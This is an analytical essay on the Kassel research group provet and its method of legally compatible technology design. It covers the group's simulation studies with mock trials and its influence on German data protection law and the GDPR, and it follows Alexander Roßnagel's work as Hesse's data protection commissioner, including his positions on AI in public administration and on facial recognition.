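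A later study examined how electronic signatures age. A signature shows who signed a file and whether anyone has changed it since, but faster computers gradually weaken the cryptography behind it, and the certificates that link it to a person expire. Schulzki-Haddouti (2003) explained in *Bedingt gerichtsfest* that certificates could be checked for only five years with ordinary providers and 30 years with accredited ones, although hospitals and land registries may need documents for much longer. A research consortium had built an archive system, ArchiSig, that collected the data needed to check signatures and renewed them before they became unsafe.

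In October 2003, provet and a Fraunhofer institute in Darmstadt brought judges, lawyers and technical experts to Heidelberg for twelve mock trials. The organisers had simulated more than 40 years of document storage. Some of the documents came from ArchiSig, while others lacked renewed signatures or the data needed to check their signatures. The judges always accepted documents with an unbroken series of signatures. When the series had gaps, the outcome was unpredictable, and the judges asked whether the owner had the motive and skill to forge the document.

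In one of the cases, a Mr Teron sued his occupational insurer for a disability pension, blaming his lung disease on work with asbestos 30 years earlier. The insurer relied on old examination reports from its ArchiSig archive that recorded nothing unusual. Mr Teron had a signed report from a private doctor who had found early damage, but he had kept the file on his own hard disks. The judge did not accept the report as genuine, and Mr Teron lost.

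The mock trials gave the archive's developers strong evidence that their system met the needs of courts. They also bore out Roßnagel's earlier forecast that information technology suits large organisations better than individuals. Mr Teron's report may have been genuine, but unlike the insurer, he could not afford a professional archive. A paper original would have spared him the problem. Protection for people in his position depends on whether someone offers them the same kind of archive, which the signature technology does not ensure.

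provet's researchers kept using the method. Roßnagel and Nebel (2014), in *Simulationsstudie Ersetzendes Scannen*, applied it to scanning that replaces paper originals. Roßnagel, Schuldt and colleagues (2014), in *Simulation Study*, used it to evaluate an application from VENUS. LOEWE describes what was probably the same trial, in which a working group wore RFID chips for two days so that a system called MyGroup could support and analyse their contacts. The researchers stored the data under pseudonyms.

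Users of the VENUS application found that it supported them well and made their work easier. But they wanted more transparency, and the researchers concluded that the system did not give users enough freedom of choice. Both are central aims of legal compatibility, yet the system fell short on them even though lawyers had worked on VENUS from the start. Deriving the right requirements was evidently not enough to satisfy users. The result also supports the use of simulation studies, because experts reviewing the design documents might not have noticed these shortcomings.

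### Design patterns for a voice assistant

The most detailed simulation study concerns a voice assistant that helped students at a German university revise for an exam. Researchers from Kassel and St. Gallen used it to test design patterns. A requirement pattern describes what a system should achieve, and a design pattern also outlines a tried solution. *Die Simulationsstudie als Evaluationsmethode* (Thies, Dickhaut and colleagues, 2020), which Roßnagel co-authored, presents the study.

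In *The role of design patterns in the development and legal assessment*, Dickhaut, Li and colleagues (2022) followed the project from the programming to the courtroom. Three developers, one of them with little programming experience, built the assistant in four weeks. They had twelve design patterns, on topics such as deletion routines, private mode and emotional data. Each pattern gave a goal, the relevant legal provisions, a solution and its likely consequences. The pattern on emotional data, for example, led the developers to have the assistant recognise emotions on the user's own device, so that it could react to swearing without linking the swearing to the student's profile.

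In interviews, the developers welcomed this help. One admitted that, before consulting a pattern, they "often did not know how to implement the requirements in practice". But the patterns only pointed towards solutions, and the developers still found some patterns vague. They had also received legal requirements from the university's legal department, so the patterns did not remove the need for lawyers.

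Students then used the assistant, and two legal experts invented four disputes based on that use. The disputes concerned the disclosure of personal data, how long the data was stored, the right to deletion, and whether the university could use an AI-based assistant in teaching at all. Student volunteers played the plaintiffs, and the university was always the defendant (Dickhaut, Janson and Leimeister, 2021, *The Hidden Value of Patterns*). Two judges and four lawyers, all with professional experience, conducted two cases in writing and two in oral hearings, which took place online in April 2020 because of the pandemic. The lawyers received the design patterns and a note that the developers had implemented them. The judges saw only what the lawyers submitted.

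The university's lawyers used the patterns to explain the technology and to argue that its developers had taken data protection seriously. In a dispute over data storage, one lawyer cited ten patterns in a written defence. This moved the argument from the general principle of collecting little data to how the assistant handled data. The judges found the explanations useful, but they did not accept a pattern as proof that the software worked as described and wanted an expert to confirm it. One judge thought a developer who could explain such precautions might receive a lower fine.

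Most of these benefits went to developers and to the defence. A lower fine helps the university and a clearer explanation helps the court, but neither makes students' data safer. The violations were fictional, and the organisers took care that none occurred while students were using the assistant. Dickhaut and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that six legal professionals and one system are a small basis for general conclusions. They also wanted some form of certification, because any company could write its own patterns and cite them in court.

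The study tests KORA only indirectly. Dickhaut's team traced its approach of making European law concrete to the review by Hoffmann and colleagues, which had drawn on KORA's design goals. But the account of how the patterns were developed describes literature reviews and two workshops with developers, not KORA's sequence of steps. The aim also changed from legal compatibility, the goal of provet's method, to legality. In 2022, Dickhaut and colleagues defined lawfulness as meeting the minimum legal requirements for bringing a system to market.

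An earlier pilot study offers a better comparison than the mock trials. Researchers randomly assigned developers to work with or without the patterns, and legal experts then assessed the prototypes. Dickhaut's team reported in 2021 that the prototypes built with patterns received significantly better ratings for lawfulness. Random assignment makes it hard to attribute the difference to more talented developers choosing the patterns. However, the ratings are experts' opinions of prototypes. To show that users were better protected, researchers would have to compare finished systems in use, for example by recording how much personal data each one collected, who gained access to it, and how often people managed to refuse or delete something.

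In *Lawfulness by design* (2023), Dickhaut, Janson and colleagues developed the patterns into a general framework for AI-based assistants under the General Data Protection Regulation, again with an experiment for developers and a legal simulation study. The learning assistant of 2020 was essentially a spoken flashcard quiz, so its results carry over only partly to assistants built on large language models. For example, under the pattern for deletion routines, developers should locate each person's data and make them separately deletable. They can do this with a student's profile in a database, but it is much harder once a model has been trained on personal data.

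## How far has the program influenced German scholarship, law and supervision?

provet's ideas have spread mainly through people who trained in the group or worked on its projects. That influence is easy to document. Influence on statutes is harder to establish, because several people were usually arguing for similar rules at the same time. Since March 2021 Roßnagel has also had a more direct way to affect technology, as data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse.

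### Scholarship

Doctoral theses provide the clearest evidence of the program's influence. Silke Jandt's 2008 thesis proposed legally compatible designs for location services, and Christian Geminn's 2014 thesis dealt with the legally compatible use of security measures in public transport. Both wrote at Kassel and used provet's term for "legally compatible", rechtsverträglich, on the title page. Hornung's career also shows continuity, since he managed the group before he became its joint head. But these examples all come from within the school, so they don't show that it persuaded anyone outside.

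Roßnagel reached a wider circle through Forum Privatheit, an interdisciplinary research network on privacy. The network's *Alexander Roßnagel wird Datenschutzbeauftragter des Landes Hessen* (2020) introduces him as its spokesman. provet coordinates the successor network, Plattform Privatheit, with Fraunhofer ISI, an institute for systems and innovation research. This puts provet's lawyers at the centre of German privacy research, although the other partners are free to use their own methods.

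Most scholars outside Kassel who have used KORA came to it through joint projects. Melanie Volkamer was running a project with Roßnagel when she explained KORA to specialists in electronic voting. The researchers in St. Gallen who tested design patterns worked with colleagues in Kassel. Boltz and colleagues pursued a similar goal with their software framework but did not build on KORA.

In *Das Scheitern von Datenschutz by Design* ("the failure of data protection by design"), Jörg Pohle (2015) lists KORA among the early attempts to turn data protection requirements into technical ones. Pohle, an outsider to the program, was then a doctoral student at Humboldt University in Berlin. He cites a provet technical report from 1992, published a year before the book on telephone systems. He acknowledges KORA in a footnote but does not apply it.

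### Earlier attempts to steer design by law

Pohle's history shows that the idea was well established in Germany before provet began. In 1972 Ulrich Seidel wanted systems to record where information came from and when it was due for deletion. A year later Adalbert Podlech proposed translating legal rules into "protective programs" that the public could inspect and that public authorities would need approval to use. In 1974 Wilhelm Steinmüller, Leonhard Ermer and Wolfgang Schimmel used the bill for a federal data protection act to derive requirements for technology, organisation and the handling of information.

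The Federal Data Protection Act of 1977 contained a design duty of its own. The government's draft had required only measures against misuse, such as unauthorised retrieval or deletion. The interior committee of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, broadened the clause to require anyone who processed personal data to take the technical and organisational measures necessary to carry out the whole act, provided that the effort was proportionate. A tax office, for example, had to keep intruders out of its files, as the draft would have required, and also organise its system so that its own staff observed the act's limits on using the data.

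According to Pohle, the supervisors then narrowed the duty again. The federal data protection commissioner, some state commissioners and officials from other supervisory authorities agreed on provisional administrative rules with interested businesses. The version printed in Hesse's official gazette in December 1978 treated the clause as concerning only data security. No parliament had voted for this change. Pohle bases the account on a wide reading of the literature and leaves the motive open. The participants may have wanted to weaken the law, or, being mostly lawyers, they may not have foreseen how their interpretation would affect the design of technology.

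In this article, Pohle complains that technical researchers pass off security as data protection, though he does not criticise provet. In his view, they rely too much on encryption, anonymisation and self-protection by users, when the real task is to control how organisations process information. The complaint would apply to only part of provet's work. Some of its design goals simply prescribe encryption, but its goals for telephone systems also gave employees some control over how their employer's equipment worked.

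His history matters more for judging provet's influence, because any later German statute with a design duty could owe something to the debates of the 1970s. A statute's similarity to provet's ideas therefore proves little about provet's influence on it. The history also suggests that the wording of a design duty has little effect if the authorities enforcing it read it narrowly.

### Signatures, online services and audits

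According to the University of Kassel, provet supplied concepts for legislation on electronic signatures, data protection in online services, and data protection audits. The university's description does not specify which clauses parliament took from provet, but comparing the statutes with what provet's members had published earlier allows a rough check.

Parliament passed the first two sets of rules together in 1997. The Signature Act set the conditions under which providers could issue certificates for secure digital signatures. Provet had already tested electronic signatures with judges and lawyers in its simulation study, so its members knew more than most about how such signatures would fare in court. The act remained in force until 2017, by which time European rules had replaced it.

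The companion act on data protection in online services came closest to provet's way of thinking. Providers had to design and select their technology with the aim of collecting no personal data or as little as possible. They also had to let customers use and pay for services anonymously or under a pseudonym, where this was technically possible and reasonable. The shop that accepts pseudonyms and cash vouchers would have met these requirements very well. The duty to minimize data is a matter of degree, like legal compatibility, because a provider can almost always collect less.

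provet had taken part in the preparations. In 1996 it wrote an expert opinion for the federal research ministry on data protection and legal certainty in online multimedia services. That makes some influence likely. But the Dutch and Ontarian data protection authorities had published a joint report in 1995 that recommended building systems around anonymity and pseudonyms. German officials could have found the idea there, or in the German literature that Pohle describes. provet's part in the debate is therefore better established than its authorship of the rule.

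The data protection audit had less success. In 2000 Roßnagel published a book that set out how companies could have their data protection examined and what a statute on this should contain. In 2001 parliament added a section to the federal data protection act that allowed manufacturers and data processors to submit their products or data protection concepts to independent experts and publish the result. The section left the procedure to a separate statute, which parliament never passed. Manufacturers that had designed their products with care therefore had no federal certificate to show customers, though Roßnagel wanted incentives of this kind.

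In 2001 Roßnagel, the computer scientist Andreas Pfitzmann and Berlin's data protection commissioner, Hansjürgen Garstka, wrote an expert report for the federal interior ministry that proposed modernising data protection law as a whole. Parliament did not carry out the overhaul. Fifteen years later the European Union replaced most of the German law in this area.

### Article 25 and the limits of its duty

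Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, is headed "data protection by design and by default". It binds controllers, the people or organisations that decide why and how to process personal data. They must take suitable technical and organisational measures to implement data protection principles, such as collecting no more data than necessary, both when they decide on the means of processing and during the processing itself. They may take into account the state of the art, the cost, the purposes of the processing and the risks to the people concerned.

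The second paragraph requires systems to process, by default, only the data needed for each specific purpose. A social network, for example, may not publish a new member's profile to an unlimited audience unless the member chooses this. Supervisory authorities can impose fines of up to 10 million euros or, for companies, 2 per cent of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

Article 25 shares provet's emphasis on early design but covers only the protection of personal data, whereas provet also derives requirements from rights and principles such as the secrecy of elections and their openness to public scrutiny. Article 25 also imposes a legal duty, but allows cost to be taken into account. An authority could fine a shop for keeping addresses it does not need, but would have great difficulty fining the shop for refusing to sell cash vouchers.

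The regulation also places the duty on controllers, who are not the party provet usually has in mind. A firm of fifty people that buys a messaging service is a controller and must answer for a design it cannot change. The manufacturer could change the design, but Article 25 does not bind it unless it also processes data as a controller. According to a recital, producers should be encouraged to take data protection into account, but recitals only explain the regulation and do not create duties.

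As commissioner, Roßnagel has criticised this arrangement. In HBDI's *Vierundfünfzigster Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz und Achter Tätigkeitsbericht zur Informationsfreiheit*, his office's report for 2025, he argued that manufacturers and service providers could usually meet the duty far more easily and cheaply than the millions of controllers who now bear it. Manufacturers and providers also know their systems better and could supply ready-made documentation. In December 2025 the national conference of data protection authorities likewise called for a reform to make manufacturers responsible.

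Roßnagel also objected to the regulation's technological neutrality. The same fifty or so substantive articles apply to an address list and to an AI system, and he thinks they are so abstract that companies cannot tell what to do. He had long argued for rules on specific technical functions. The European legislature chose the opposite approach, so there is good reason not to credit provet with the regulation, even though one of the regulation's articles resembles the group's programme. Pohle traces the phrase "privacy by design" to the Canadian privacy commissioner Ann Cavoukian and the underlying idea to the 1960s.

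### Roßnagel as commissioner

Hesse's parliament elected Roßnagel as the state's data protection commissioner on 10 December 2020, and he took office on 1 March 2021. Forum Privatheit described his main aim as building data protection into information systems. In 2024 he chaired the national conference of data protection authorities. His office, known by its German initials HBDI, still listed him as its head on an organisation chart of 20 August 2026 (HBDI (2026)).

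The post gave him powers that a research group lacks. A commissioner can inspect companies and authorities, order changes and impose fines. But he can enforce only what the law requires. When he wants a design that goes further, he has to persuade people, much as provet does.

Complaints also take up much of the office's time. In 2025 they rose by 58 per cent to 6,070, while the number of staff stayed the same. The office issued 124 formal orders, 47 of them fines. Roßnagel warned that longer waiting times had become unavoidable. With this caseload, the office has little time for systems that nobody has complained about yet, where early advice would take the least effort.

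The payment card for asylum seekers is one example of such advice. In January 2024, fourteen of the sixteen German states decided to buy a card system together. The Hessian government asked Roßnagel to bring in data protection early, and he led a small working group from four state authorities. The group commented on the technical and legal requirements in the tender documents and advised on a model assessment of the risks to cardholders. According to HBDI, the states adopted nearly all of the group's recommendations.

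Here a public authority applied provet's principle of early design, when changing a requirement meant editing a document. However, the account comes from the office that gave the advice, and it does not compare what happened to cardholders' data with what would have happened without that advice. Politicians had also decided to introduce a card before the group began its work. Its members could influence how the card worked, but an assessment of constitutional compatibility would also have covered how paying by card instead of cash affects the freedom of people who depend on the card.

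By contrast, authorities and companies were already using Microsoft 365, the cloud version of Microsoft's office software, when the national conference found in November 2022 that they could not show their use was lawful. The conference had seven objections to Microsoft's standard data processing contract. Roßnagel negotiated with the company from July 2024 to November 2025, then concluded in a 137-page report that organisations in Hesse could use the product lawfully if they followed his recommendations.

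Microsoft now processed almost all personal data within the European Economic Area, had revised the contract for public bodies and gave customers material for their documentation. A new EU-US agreement had also made it easier to send data to the United States. Roßnagel did not test the individual services technically, so his approval covers the contract and Microsoft's explanations more than the software's behaviour. The case supports provet's claim that late changes are laborious, but it also shows that a regulator can still obtain some of them from a very large manufacturer, even though the law places most of the duties on its customers.

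Roßnagel also had some success with legislation. In HBDI's *Dreiundfünfzigster Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz und Siebter Tätigkeitsbericht zur Informationsfreiheit* (2025), which covers 2024, he wrote that most of his criticisms of two Hessian bills, on the police and on the domestic intelligence service, had led to amendments. This claim is more specific than provet's about the 1990s because it ties his comments to particular bills. But it is still his own account, and he was advising as commissioner, as any holder of that office would.

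### Live facial recognition in Frankfurt

One of those laws, the Hessian police act, governs a use of AI that might have come from Roßnagel's forecasts of the 1980s. Since July 2025 the Frankfurt police have been testing live facial recognition with cameras in the district around the main station. The act allows them to use it to search for people who pose a terrorist threat, and for missing people and victims of kidnapping, human trafficking or sexual exploitation. A judge must approve each use, but in urgent cases the approval can come afterwards.

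The police had to consult Roßnagel before starting the pilot. He found no decisive objections to it, but commented on matters such as logging, deletion, access to the data and public notices. He wanted the police to use the trial to identify and answer the open questions, and he gave no opinion on permanent operation. His office, the HBDI, says the consultation was neither a full examination of the documents nor comprehensive advice. Because judges authorise the searches, the office has little power to review them individually.

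His conclusion concerns the legality of a limited trial, but the test he developed as a scholar is broader. An assessor would have to predict whether people will avoid the district, or a demonstration there, once they know that cameras can recognise faces, and whether parliament will later extend the list of permitted searches. A commissioner with six weeks to respond to a consultation would find it hard to make those predictions.

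### AI in public administration

Roßnagel's office has dealt directly with the design of systems that use language models. In October 2025 the national conference published guidance, with his office's help, on retrieval-augmented generation, a design that partly avoids the difficulty of deleting one person's data from a trained model. The system first searches a separate collection of documents for passages relevant to a question, then passes them to the language model, which uses them to write the answer.

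If a city administration keeps its residents' data in the collection and does not train the model on them, it can correct or delete an entry as in any other database. It may also be able to use a smaller model on its own computers, which reduces its dependence on American or Chinese companies. HBDI acknowledges that this design does not settle whether the developers were allowed to train the model on personal data, and that operators will probably need further safeguards such as filters. The reasoning resembles provet's because it compares technical designs by how well people can exercise their rights under each. But HBDI does not refer to KORA here, and a data protection engineer with no connection to Kassel could have reached the same result.

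Roßnagel also wants a state law on AI in the administration. Private companies can sometimes rely on their legitimate interests to train a model on personal data, but authorities carrying out official tasks cannot. He proposed that the law expressly allow authorities to train and use AI. They would have to anonymise or pseudonymise personal data first, unless this would make effective training or use impossible or disproportionately difficult. He also suggested considering a right, modelled on a law in Schleswig-Holstein, to have a human review an AI-based decision on request within a month. A bill from the Greens prompted these proposals, but the majority in the responsible committee of Hesse's parliament rejected the bill.

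Part of this proposal is hard to reconcile with his test from the 1980s. Roßnagel wants the law to determine how people can have data corrected or deleted "under the limited conditions of AI", and notes that European law permits restrictions on these rights. A clear rule may be better than a right that nobody can enforce. But his earlier test measures changes against the current level of protection, so a weaker right to deletion would be a loss that the benefits of AI would have to outweigh.

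Roßnagel opposed the federal government's 2025 plan to make the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications and energy, responsible for high-risk AI systems used in policing, elections, border control and the courts. He pointed out that data protection authorities would still have to examine the same systems under their own law, so two authorities would supervise the same use of data. Under the EU's AI Act, the data protection authorities were meant to supervise these systems. Roßnagel's own office would have gained responsibilities under the arrangement he preferred, but that does not weaken his point about duplication.

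Enforcement against foreign developers has produced modest results so far. In February 2025 Roßnagel and six other state commissioners opened an investigation into DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot is available in German. They doubted that users' data were adequately protected on servers in China. The company appointed a representative in the EU, as the law requires, only after the investigation had begun. The appointment gives the authorities a point of contact but does not by itself give them influence over how the chatbot handles data.

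Roßnagel's latest proposals concern the data protection authorities. The federal government wants to reform the supervision of private companies by the end of 2027 and may move powers from the states to the federal commissioner. He opposes full centralisation, but in his report for 2025 he supported giving the federal commissioner sole responsibility for advising providers of widely used services on data protection by design. He also wanted the federal commissioner to represent all the authorities when technical standards are written. In August 2026 HBDI's *10 Vorschläge zur Modernisierung der Datenschutzaufsicht* (2026) repeated his demand that parliament give the national conference a statutory basis. Under his earlier proposal, the conference's majority decisions would bind every member, so a manufacturer could no longer receive different answers about the same product from different states.
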